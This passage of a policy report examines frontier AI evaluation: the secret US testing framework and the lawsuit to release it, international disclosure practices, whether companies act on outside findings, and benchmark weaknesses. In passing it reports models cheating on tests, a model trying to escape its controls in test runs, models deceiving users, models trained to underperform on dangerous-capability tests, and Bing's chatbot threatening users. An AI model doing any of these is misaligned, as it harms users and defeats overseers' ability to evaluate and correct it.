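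The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those "covered frontier models" for access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval for a model.

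About a week after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to the *Wall Street Journal*, which cited people familiar with the matter. CAISI still published its evaluation of China's GLM-5.2 in July and its joint assessment with the UK of Kimi K3 two weeks later. The instruction may not have covered Chinese models, or it may have taken time to have an effect.

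In early August, a White House official said the voluntary testing framework was complete, but the White House didn't publish it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, so it wouldn't cover biological weapons or children's use of chatbots. Also in August, Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

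On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued on 1 September, and nine days later CBS News reported that the framework was still not public. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

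Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the framework itself and the legal authority for it. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The government did have to provide an index of what it withheld, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

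| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privileged advice and discussion |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice and discussion |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same law, and confidential business information |

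The index shows that the framework is seven pages long, but not what it requires of companies or which ones take part. The public also can't read the draft order, which the government cites for the framework's legal authority. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons when it published its summary on 6 November.

By November, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president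 could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and because the centre isn't publishing, outsiders would have trouble telling whether its findings had changed.

### How much needs to be secret?

The government says that releasing the classified records could cause "grave damage to national security". Parts of this argument are strong. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers do the same. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train on them and the scores would become meaningless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) makes a related case for privacy on both sides when outsiders test a closed model.

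There are also reasons to protect the names of trusted partners. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A public list would also show hackers which firms had early access to a powerful hacking tool, and some of those firms may run power stations or banks.

Some secrecy also helps defenders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new way to attack. If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, keeping the flaw secret for a few weeks may give the hospitals time to fix it.

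The objections are mostly about the rules, not the test questions. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the same official writes the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, check the process. Secret tests can therefore have an outside check, though the public would still have to trust the checkers.

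Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) makes a more political argument in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen writes that the public shouldn't simply trust the administration to be fair, because it has used its regulatory power to favour some companies and has retaliated against others. Allen also says the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That goes further than the order, which gives the government no power to block a release. But a company that wants federal contracts may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Without the text of the framework, it's impossible to know how much pressure it puts on companies.

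Secrecy also has drawbacks even when the officials are honest and competent. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that reviewed public documentation from 13 organisations, argues that private disclosure can't create the trust that public transparency does. Knowing that the NSA has tested a model is of little use to a hospital deciding whether to use it if the hospital can't see the results.

The case for secrecy is convincing for test questions and for attacks that still work, but much weaker for the procedure. Criminals are unlikely to benefit from knowing who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. Some results can be public too. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 reported how many steps of a simulated attack the model completed, without explaining how to carry out the attack. The government may not want to disclose what an unreleased American model can do, but it could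 still publish a summary after the release.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The public has a similar interest in seeing AI test results, but publishing them could help someone cause harm in a way that crash data doesn't.

### What do the UK and China publish?

The UK's AI Security Institute is also part of a government. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as helping governments understand the safety of advanced AI, which doesn't in itself require it to tell the public anything. But the institute does publish results, including how often models cheat on its tests and its assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI.

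The British institute also has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISI. The ABC News story puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK. Money alone doesn't explain the difference in openness, because CAISI was publishing reports on a small budget until the summer.

British openness also has limits. In the review by Staufer and colleagues, the government institutes' reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 each averaged 1.25 out of 2, well above the overall average of 0.86. Both reports gave a lot of information about the tests but only minimal information about what access the companies had allowed the testers.

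Chinese developers publish far less. Of the 31 Chinese models with published safety results mentioned earlier, only nine had those results available by release, according to China Economic Review. People who used the other 22 at release could not check the safety results first.

### Did companies act on what outsiders found?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They then looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had responded to them.

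Most of the findings in those reports didn't call for a response, so the researchers narrowed them down.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate response documented by the company | 154 |

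The researchers used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a safety hazard. This was sensible, because a company can't easily call a finding irrelevant if its own policy lists that kind of danger.

The study found no qualifying company response to 154 of 179 findings, or 86 percent. This doesn't mean that AI companies ignore 86 percent of evaluation findings. The 179 are about a sixth of all the findings, and the study counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

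Suppose an outside tester finds that a model will help with a cyberattack if the user splits the request into small steps. Here is how the definition would apply to several possible reactions, assuming that the fix is proportionate to the risk:

| What the company does | Documented response? |
|---|---|
| Adds a filter and publicly says it did so because of the finding | Yes |
| Announces the same filter without mentioning the finding | No |
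| Adds the filter without telling anyone | No |
| Publicly thanks the tester but changes nothing | No |
| Investigates and correctly concludes that the finding was a mistake | No |

The second and third companies fixed the problem, and the fifth had none. A company may have good reasons not to publicise a fix, for instance if the details would help attackers get round it. So a company with no documented response may still have acted.

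Of the 179 findings, 25 (14 percent) have a documented response. Companies may have quietly dealt with some or all of the other 154, so the study can't establish where the true response rate falls between 14 and 100 percent. It concludes only that there is limited public evidence of companies consistently responding in a way that others can verify.

There are other reasons to treat the 86 percent as approximate. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement, and companies had less time to respond to findings from August 2026 than to those from 2023. The error could also run in the other direction, because a company could announce a new safeguard that didn't work. Casper also co-wrote *Audit Cards* and the paper by Charnock and colleagues on access, so much of the research in this area comes from a small group of people who favour stronger outside scrutiny. That doesn't make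 the counts wrong, but it would be valuable for someone less involved to repeat the study.

A direct way to learn more would be to rerun the original tests on each company's current models. If the split-up request no longer worked, the company had probably fixed something, though perhaps for unrelated reasons. If it still worked a year later, it would be much harder to explain the company's silence by supposing that it had responded privately.

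A hospital or a government department that reads about a serious flaw usually can't find out whether the company has fixed it. Companies can document a response when they want to. OpenAI, for example, documented that it had cut its models off from the live internet.

Policymakers also rarely responded. The Belfer Center study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, and only one case involved binding action. (This percentage isn't directly comparable with the 86 percent, which covers only the 179 significant-risk findings.) A single test result will often be too narrow to justify a new law, so a rate near 100 percent would be unrealistic. But one binding action in almost three and a half years suggests that evaluations have so far had very little legal force.

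The study compares evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies would respond to risks more consistently if they had formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. A car manufacturer has to act when a safety regulator finds a dangerous fault, but an AI company that gets a worrying report from METR usually doesn't.

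## Why do the gaps persist, and what would close them?

The gaps persist mainly because the people who build evaluations seldom have to make the decisions that others want to base on the results. Cost matters too, but it can't explain why so many cheap improvements haven't been made. Government testers from several countries agree on some sensible remedies, but no published trial seems to show that any of these remedies has changed a decision.

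### Whom benchmarks serve

Hardy and colleagues recount that the first benchmarks measured the performance of computer hardware, and that public agencies used them to compare vendors fairly. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a standard test of speech-to-text systems. The test was quick, so researchers could check every change to a program and keep whatever raised the score. Benchmarks have since grown from a tool for funding decisions into the main way to justify a new method in machine learning, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

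Governments now write hardly any of the benchmarks that leading AI developers cite. Baack and colleagues examined 231 benchmarks that 11 of these developers highlighted when they announced models in 2025. About 44 percent of the people who wrote the benchmarks worked in industry, 39 percent in academia and 0.4 percent for a government. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks test maths at least in part, a subject that hardly came up in the polls and interviews about what people want to know.

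This explains a lot, but an industry test can still address a public question, as OpenAI's test of office work does. The DARPA example shows that a government can get a test for its own purposes if it pays for one.

### Time and money

Even a simple test takes time and money to set up. In the podcast *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024), Jones, a researcher at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, says that Anthropic needed a few engineers and a couple of months to set up one widely used public benchmark. He guesses that this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) describes tests of agents as increasingly costly and complex.

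Publication is also slow. Leading AI conferences usually publish papers five or six months after the submission deadline, although many researchers post drafts earlier. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of the tasks models can complete more than doubles in those five or six months.

Having AI models grade the answers saves money, but the savings are limited. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that AI judges are biased in their own favour. Testers can correct for this with a sample of answers graded by people. But if the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction adds no more precision than doubling the number of human grades would. If experts grade 500 answers, for example, the result can be at most as precise as 1,000 expert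 grades, however many thousands of answers the AI judge grades.

Some of these gaps would cost little to close, so cost is a poor explanation for why they persist. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for repeating the results. Writing down a prompt or a margin of error costs almost nothing compared with training a model. Developers also spend money on evaluations when the score matters to them. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

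### What developers, academics and testers gain

One researcher told Hardy and colleagues that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher." Careful work on test data has low status in machine learning, so a scientist who spends a year showing that a popular test measures the wrong thing may help their career less than one whose model scores well on it.

Developers have reasons to publish good results and avoid recording bad ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a danger in a document, an opposing lawyer could use it in court. Jones describes a related problem with voluntary testing. If one company lets a government institute test its model and the institute finds faults, that company looks worse than rivals whose models have the same faults but were never tested.

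Outside testers want attention for their work, and Leicht argues that this favours dramatic findings. "Model could deceive its users" makes almost as good a headline if the model deceives them in 1 percent of runs as in 50 percent, so testers have little incentive to measure the rate carefully. An alarming result can even help the developer, because a model that finds dangerous software flaws sounds like a very good programmer.

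Some safety tests reward developers for something other than safety. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present its higher scores as a safety improvement, which critics call "safetywashing".

Incentives fit the pattern of missing information better than cost does. For example, companies report much more about hate speech, which could embarrass them, than about the people who label their data. But most of this evidence is interviews and argument, and nobody has measured how much evaluations would improve if the incentives changed.

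### Have regulators said what they need?

Companies and academics told Jones and his colleagues in early 2024 that they would love regulators to say which evaluations regulators need. Without that guidance, Jones says, both will pursue whatever they find most interesting or care about most. The companies' complaint is somewhat self-serving, since it blames others for the lack of good tests.

It is also less true now, at least for catastrophic risks, because of the EU's Code of Practice and, for hacking, the US government's testing framework. There is much less guidance on everyday questions, such as whether a chatbot gives safe advice to someone with diabetes.

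Regulators may also lack the staff to work out what to ask for. When Jones spoke, he thought the European AI Office had fewer than 100 people to cover its whole field.

Gaps can persist even after people say what they need. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study that compared what medical practitioners said they wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks. The tasks practitioners requested most urgently had no benchmark. Practitioners who answer a survey can't make anyone build a test, but a regulator can often require or fund one.

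### The case for using benchmarks anyway

Hardt accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks and still thinks they have worked. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put test questions on the internet for everyone to use, when statistical theory required keeping them locked away, and the field still progressed.

He attributes this to rankings being much more stable than scores, which is also why Koyejo calls a benchmark a compass. Researchers built an image collection called ImageNot, which differs from the ImageNet benchmark in almost everything except size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

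Hardt doubts that rankings of today's language models are equally reliable. One reason is that some models were trained more on material like the test, though testers can correct for this by first giving every model the same extra training. A harder problem is that when many tests are combined into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order at the top.

Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests, and a leaderboard ranks models by their average place. Then someone adds model C, which comes last on the three tests that A wins and second on the two that B wins.

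| Model | Average place without C | Average place with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | – | 2.6 |

Model B has overtaken model A, although neither has changed. Better reporting wouldn't fix this, because it comes from how the table combines the results. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable."

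The researcher David Manheim warns in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. He argues that policymakers will make decisions about AI regardless, and without evaluations they would have to rely on impressions or on what companies tell them.

A mediocre test can be a great help in choosing a product but a questionable basis for banning one. In an invented example, ten of 100 medical chatbots give dangerous advice. A test flags seven of those ten, but also 18 of the 90 safe ones. A hospital that picks a chatbot at random has a 10 percent chance of getting a dangerous one, but only a 4 percent chance if it picks from the 75 that the test didn't flag. A regulator that banned every flagged chatbot would ban 18 safe products to stop seven dangerous ones, and would still miss three.

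This works only if people know roughly how often the test is wrong. Manheim accepts that users need to know what the testers did and what the result implies, and that there must be a plan for what happens next. Strictly speaking, information that changes nobody's actions has no value. Leicht goes further and argues that inaction does harm. If companies keep releasing models despite alarming results, people learn to ignore the next one, which may be the one that matters.

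### Shared standards

Government testers have made the most progress on shared standards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the European Union and nine countries, among them the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agree. The table matches each point with a problem it could reduce.

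| Point of agreement | Problem it could reduce |
|---|---|
| Say what the evaluation is for before building it | Scores that don't bear on any decision |
| Explain the methods so that others can repeat the test | Results nobody can check |
| Choose between testing a model's best performance and its normal use | Results from a set-up that real users won't have |
| Check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts | Cheating and grading errors |
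| Report each evaluation separately | A vague verdict based on many different tests |
| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | Officials who misread a result |
| Strengthen validity, including with estimates of uncertainty | Leads that are only luck |
| Consider different languages and cultures | Safeguards that work only in English |

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance based on this work, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). But it covers only automated evaluations, which score answers without direct human judgement, so it leaves out the uplift studies and large field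 trials that come closest to real use.

The points members haven't settled are probably the more important ones. They disagree about whether evaluations should always use a risk model, although without one it's hard to say what a score means for public safety. They also haven't agreed on what evaluators should prioritise, how flexible report templates should be, how to test the whole AI systems that people use, or how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model. Even when members agree on a principle, there's no guarantee that they will follow it. The US, for example, keeps its testing framework secret although it belongs to a network that favours transparent evaluations.

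Common tests would make models easier to compare. In Baack and colleagues' data, 63 percent of the benchmarks were each highlighted by only one developer. Companies may run more of the same tests than they advertise, but readers of their announcements can't compare the results. But a standard public test also gives every developer the same target to train for. Manheim notes that tests for auditing may need to stay private for this reason. As with the US government's tests, the rules for running and reporting them could still be public.

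### Decide first, then test

Deciding what a result is for would close the gap between the score and the question, and it takes little effort. Suppose a school district wants to buy an AI maths tutor. Before any testing, it could write down that it will buy the tutor only if fewer than one in 100 of its explanations to 11-year-olds contains a serious error. The testers would then know whose questions to use, what counts as a failure, and that a score on a graduate science test is irrelevant. They could also work out how many answers to check. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, they would need about 300 in a row without a serious error.

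Wei similarly advises evaluators who want to influence policy to choose capabilities that officials care about and can act on, then tie the results to a risk model and a threshold. A fixed threshold helps because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and people can get used to small increases that add up to a large one. But Wei acknowledges that this approach may favour capabilities that aren't the most worrying. A danger that no existing law covers could go untested, so it would be wise to spend part of the budget on questions that officials can't yet act on.

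Leicht would also like evaluations to lead to a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. A separate body could make it by combining several results, so the technical team running the tests wouldn't have to decide how much risk society should accept.

### Plain headlines

Wei estimates that officials may have about a minute for a one-page summary, so evaluators need to state the main finding briefly. But a short statement can leave out the conditions of the test. "The model tried to escape its controls" and "The model tried to escape its controls in three of 100 runs, after testers told it to reach its goal at any cost" could describe the same experiment. Leicht observes that people who already worry about AI tend to notice what the model did, while sceptics notice that the testers pushed it. The longer sentence is still short enough for a headline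 finding, and it gives both groups less room to misread the result.

Clear wording can't rescue a poor test. If anything, it helps a misleading result travel further.

### Who should help write the tests?

Evaluators hardly ever involve the people AI systems affect. Jones and his colleagues asked almost everyone they interviewed whether they did this, and nearly all said no. Jones would like the public to have a say in which risks to test and how much risk to accept, and a diverse group of people to take part in the testing.

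This would be most useful for questions of value, where experts have no special authority. Parents can say what they want a chatbot to tell a nine-year-old about death, even though they can't tell whether a virology rubric is correct. An interviewee in the study by Hardy and colleagues let subject experts rewrite a grading rubric and see how the grades changed. Parents might be able to do the same with sample replies to children, to find out whether their rules reward the answers they like.

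Choosing the parents would be difficult. Volunteers may have stronger views than most people, and a company could pick a friendly panel and then advertise its approval. A random sample of parents, paid for their time, would cost more but be easier to defend.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's website that gives its writers' own views, combines many of these remedies. It recommends balancing standard and local tests so that evaluations can fit different languages and uses. It also recommends testing throughout a system's life, training qualified examiners, and using different tests for companies that build models and companies that adapt them. Industry, governments, academics and civil society would help develop the tests.

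The essay argues that standard evaluations would cut costs for companies that operate in several countries and help new ones enter the market. That seems plausible, but such a plan is most likely to fail over who should pay for the examiners and who decides when industry and civil society disagree, and the essay addresses neither question.

### Has any remedy changed a decision?

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a clearer report, a shared standard or a public panel led to a different decision. Test results have changed decisions in individual cases. One scientist told Hardy and colleagues that his company's developers went back to find a mistake before release because a score had fallen. Jones credits OpenAI with holding back a powerful voice-cloning model after its evaluations showed that people could use it for large-scale fraud. In both cases, the people who received the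 result could act on it immediately, which most regulators can't do.

A trial of plain headlines wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could randomly give 200 officials either a developer's full report or a one-page summary of the same results, then ask whether they would approve the model for a benefits office. The cases should include some models that later failed in use and some that worked well. Researchers could then check whether the summary improved the officials' decisions, since it would do harm if it only made them more confident.

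### Should rules wait for better evidence?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to give reasonable assurance that their models wouldn't cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. Jones was asked that August whether tests could establish this, and he said that with current tests "we just don't know." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

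Many researchers and investors also want strong evidence before governments adopt strict rules. Seventeen academics, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". The investor Martin Casado first wants to know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Weak tests can lead to the wrong rules. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays very accurately but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. A regulator who trusted the score would have approved a tool that was best at finding patients who were already getting treatment. A law that set a minimum score on a "safetywashed" benchmark would reward companies for building more capable models. A law that restricted models with high scores on tests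 of dangerous abilities would give developers a reason to train their models to do badly on those tests, which researchers have shown is possible.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding proof first biases attention towards harms that are easy to measure and have already happened. Companies also control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and by the calculation for clean tests, nine successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

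The tobacco industry delayed rules for years by calling for more evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Process rules govern how they do it, such as a duty to register large models or report incidents. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while the UK and the US each had only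 one, a government AI institute. California's later law, SB 53, relies heavily on publishing risk assessments and reporting incidents, so it is much closer to this approach than SB 1047 was.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because a duty to report incidents is hardly "highly committal". They can still disagree about the burden. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of some unnecessary registration paperwork negligible, which is probably right, but testing is more burdensome. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Jones, worries about 14 national institutes each demanding its own evaluations, which would strain a small company much more than OpenAI. Companies may also fear that what they disclose will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed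 to work.

Reporting duties could also show which tests are worth using in law. Jones points out that no historical record links pre-release test results to what happened after release. If developers had to report both, researchers could check after a few years whether the models that did badly on a test had caused more harm, and legislators could stop relying on tests that didn't predict harm.
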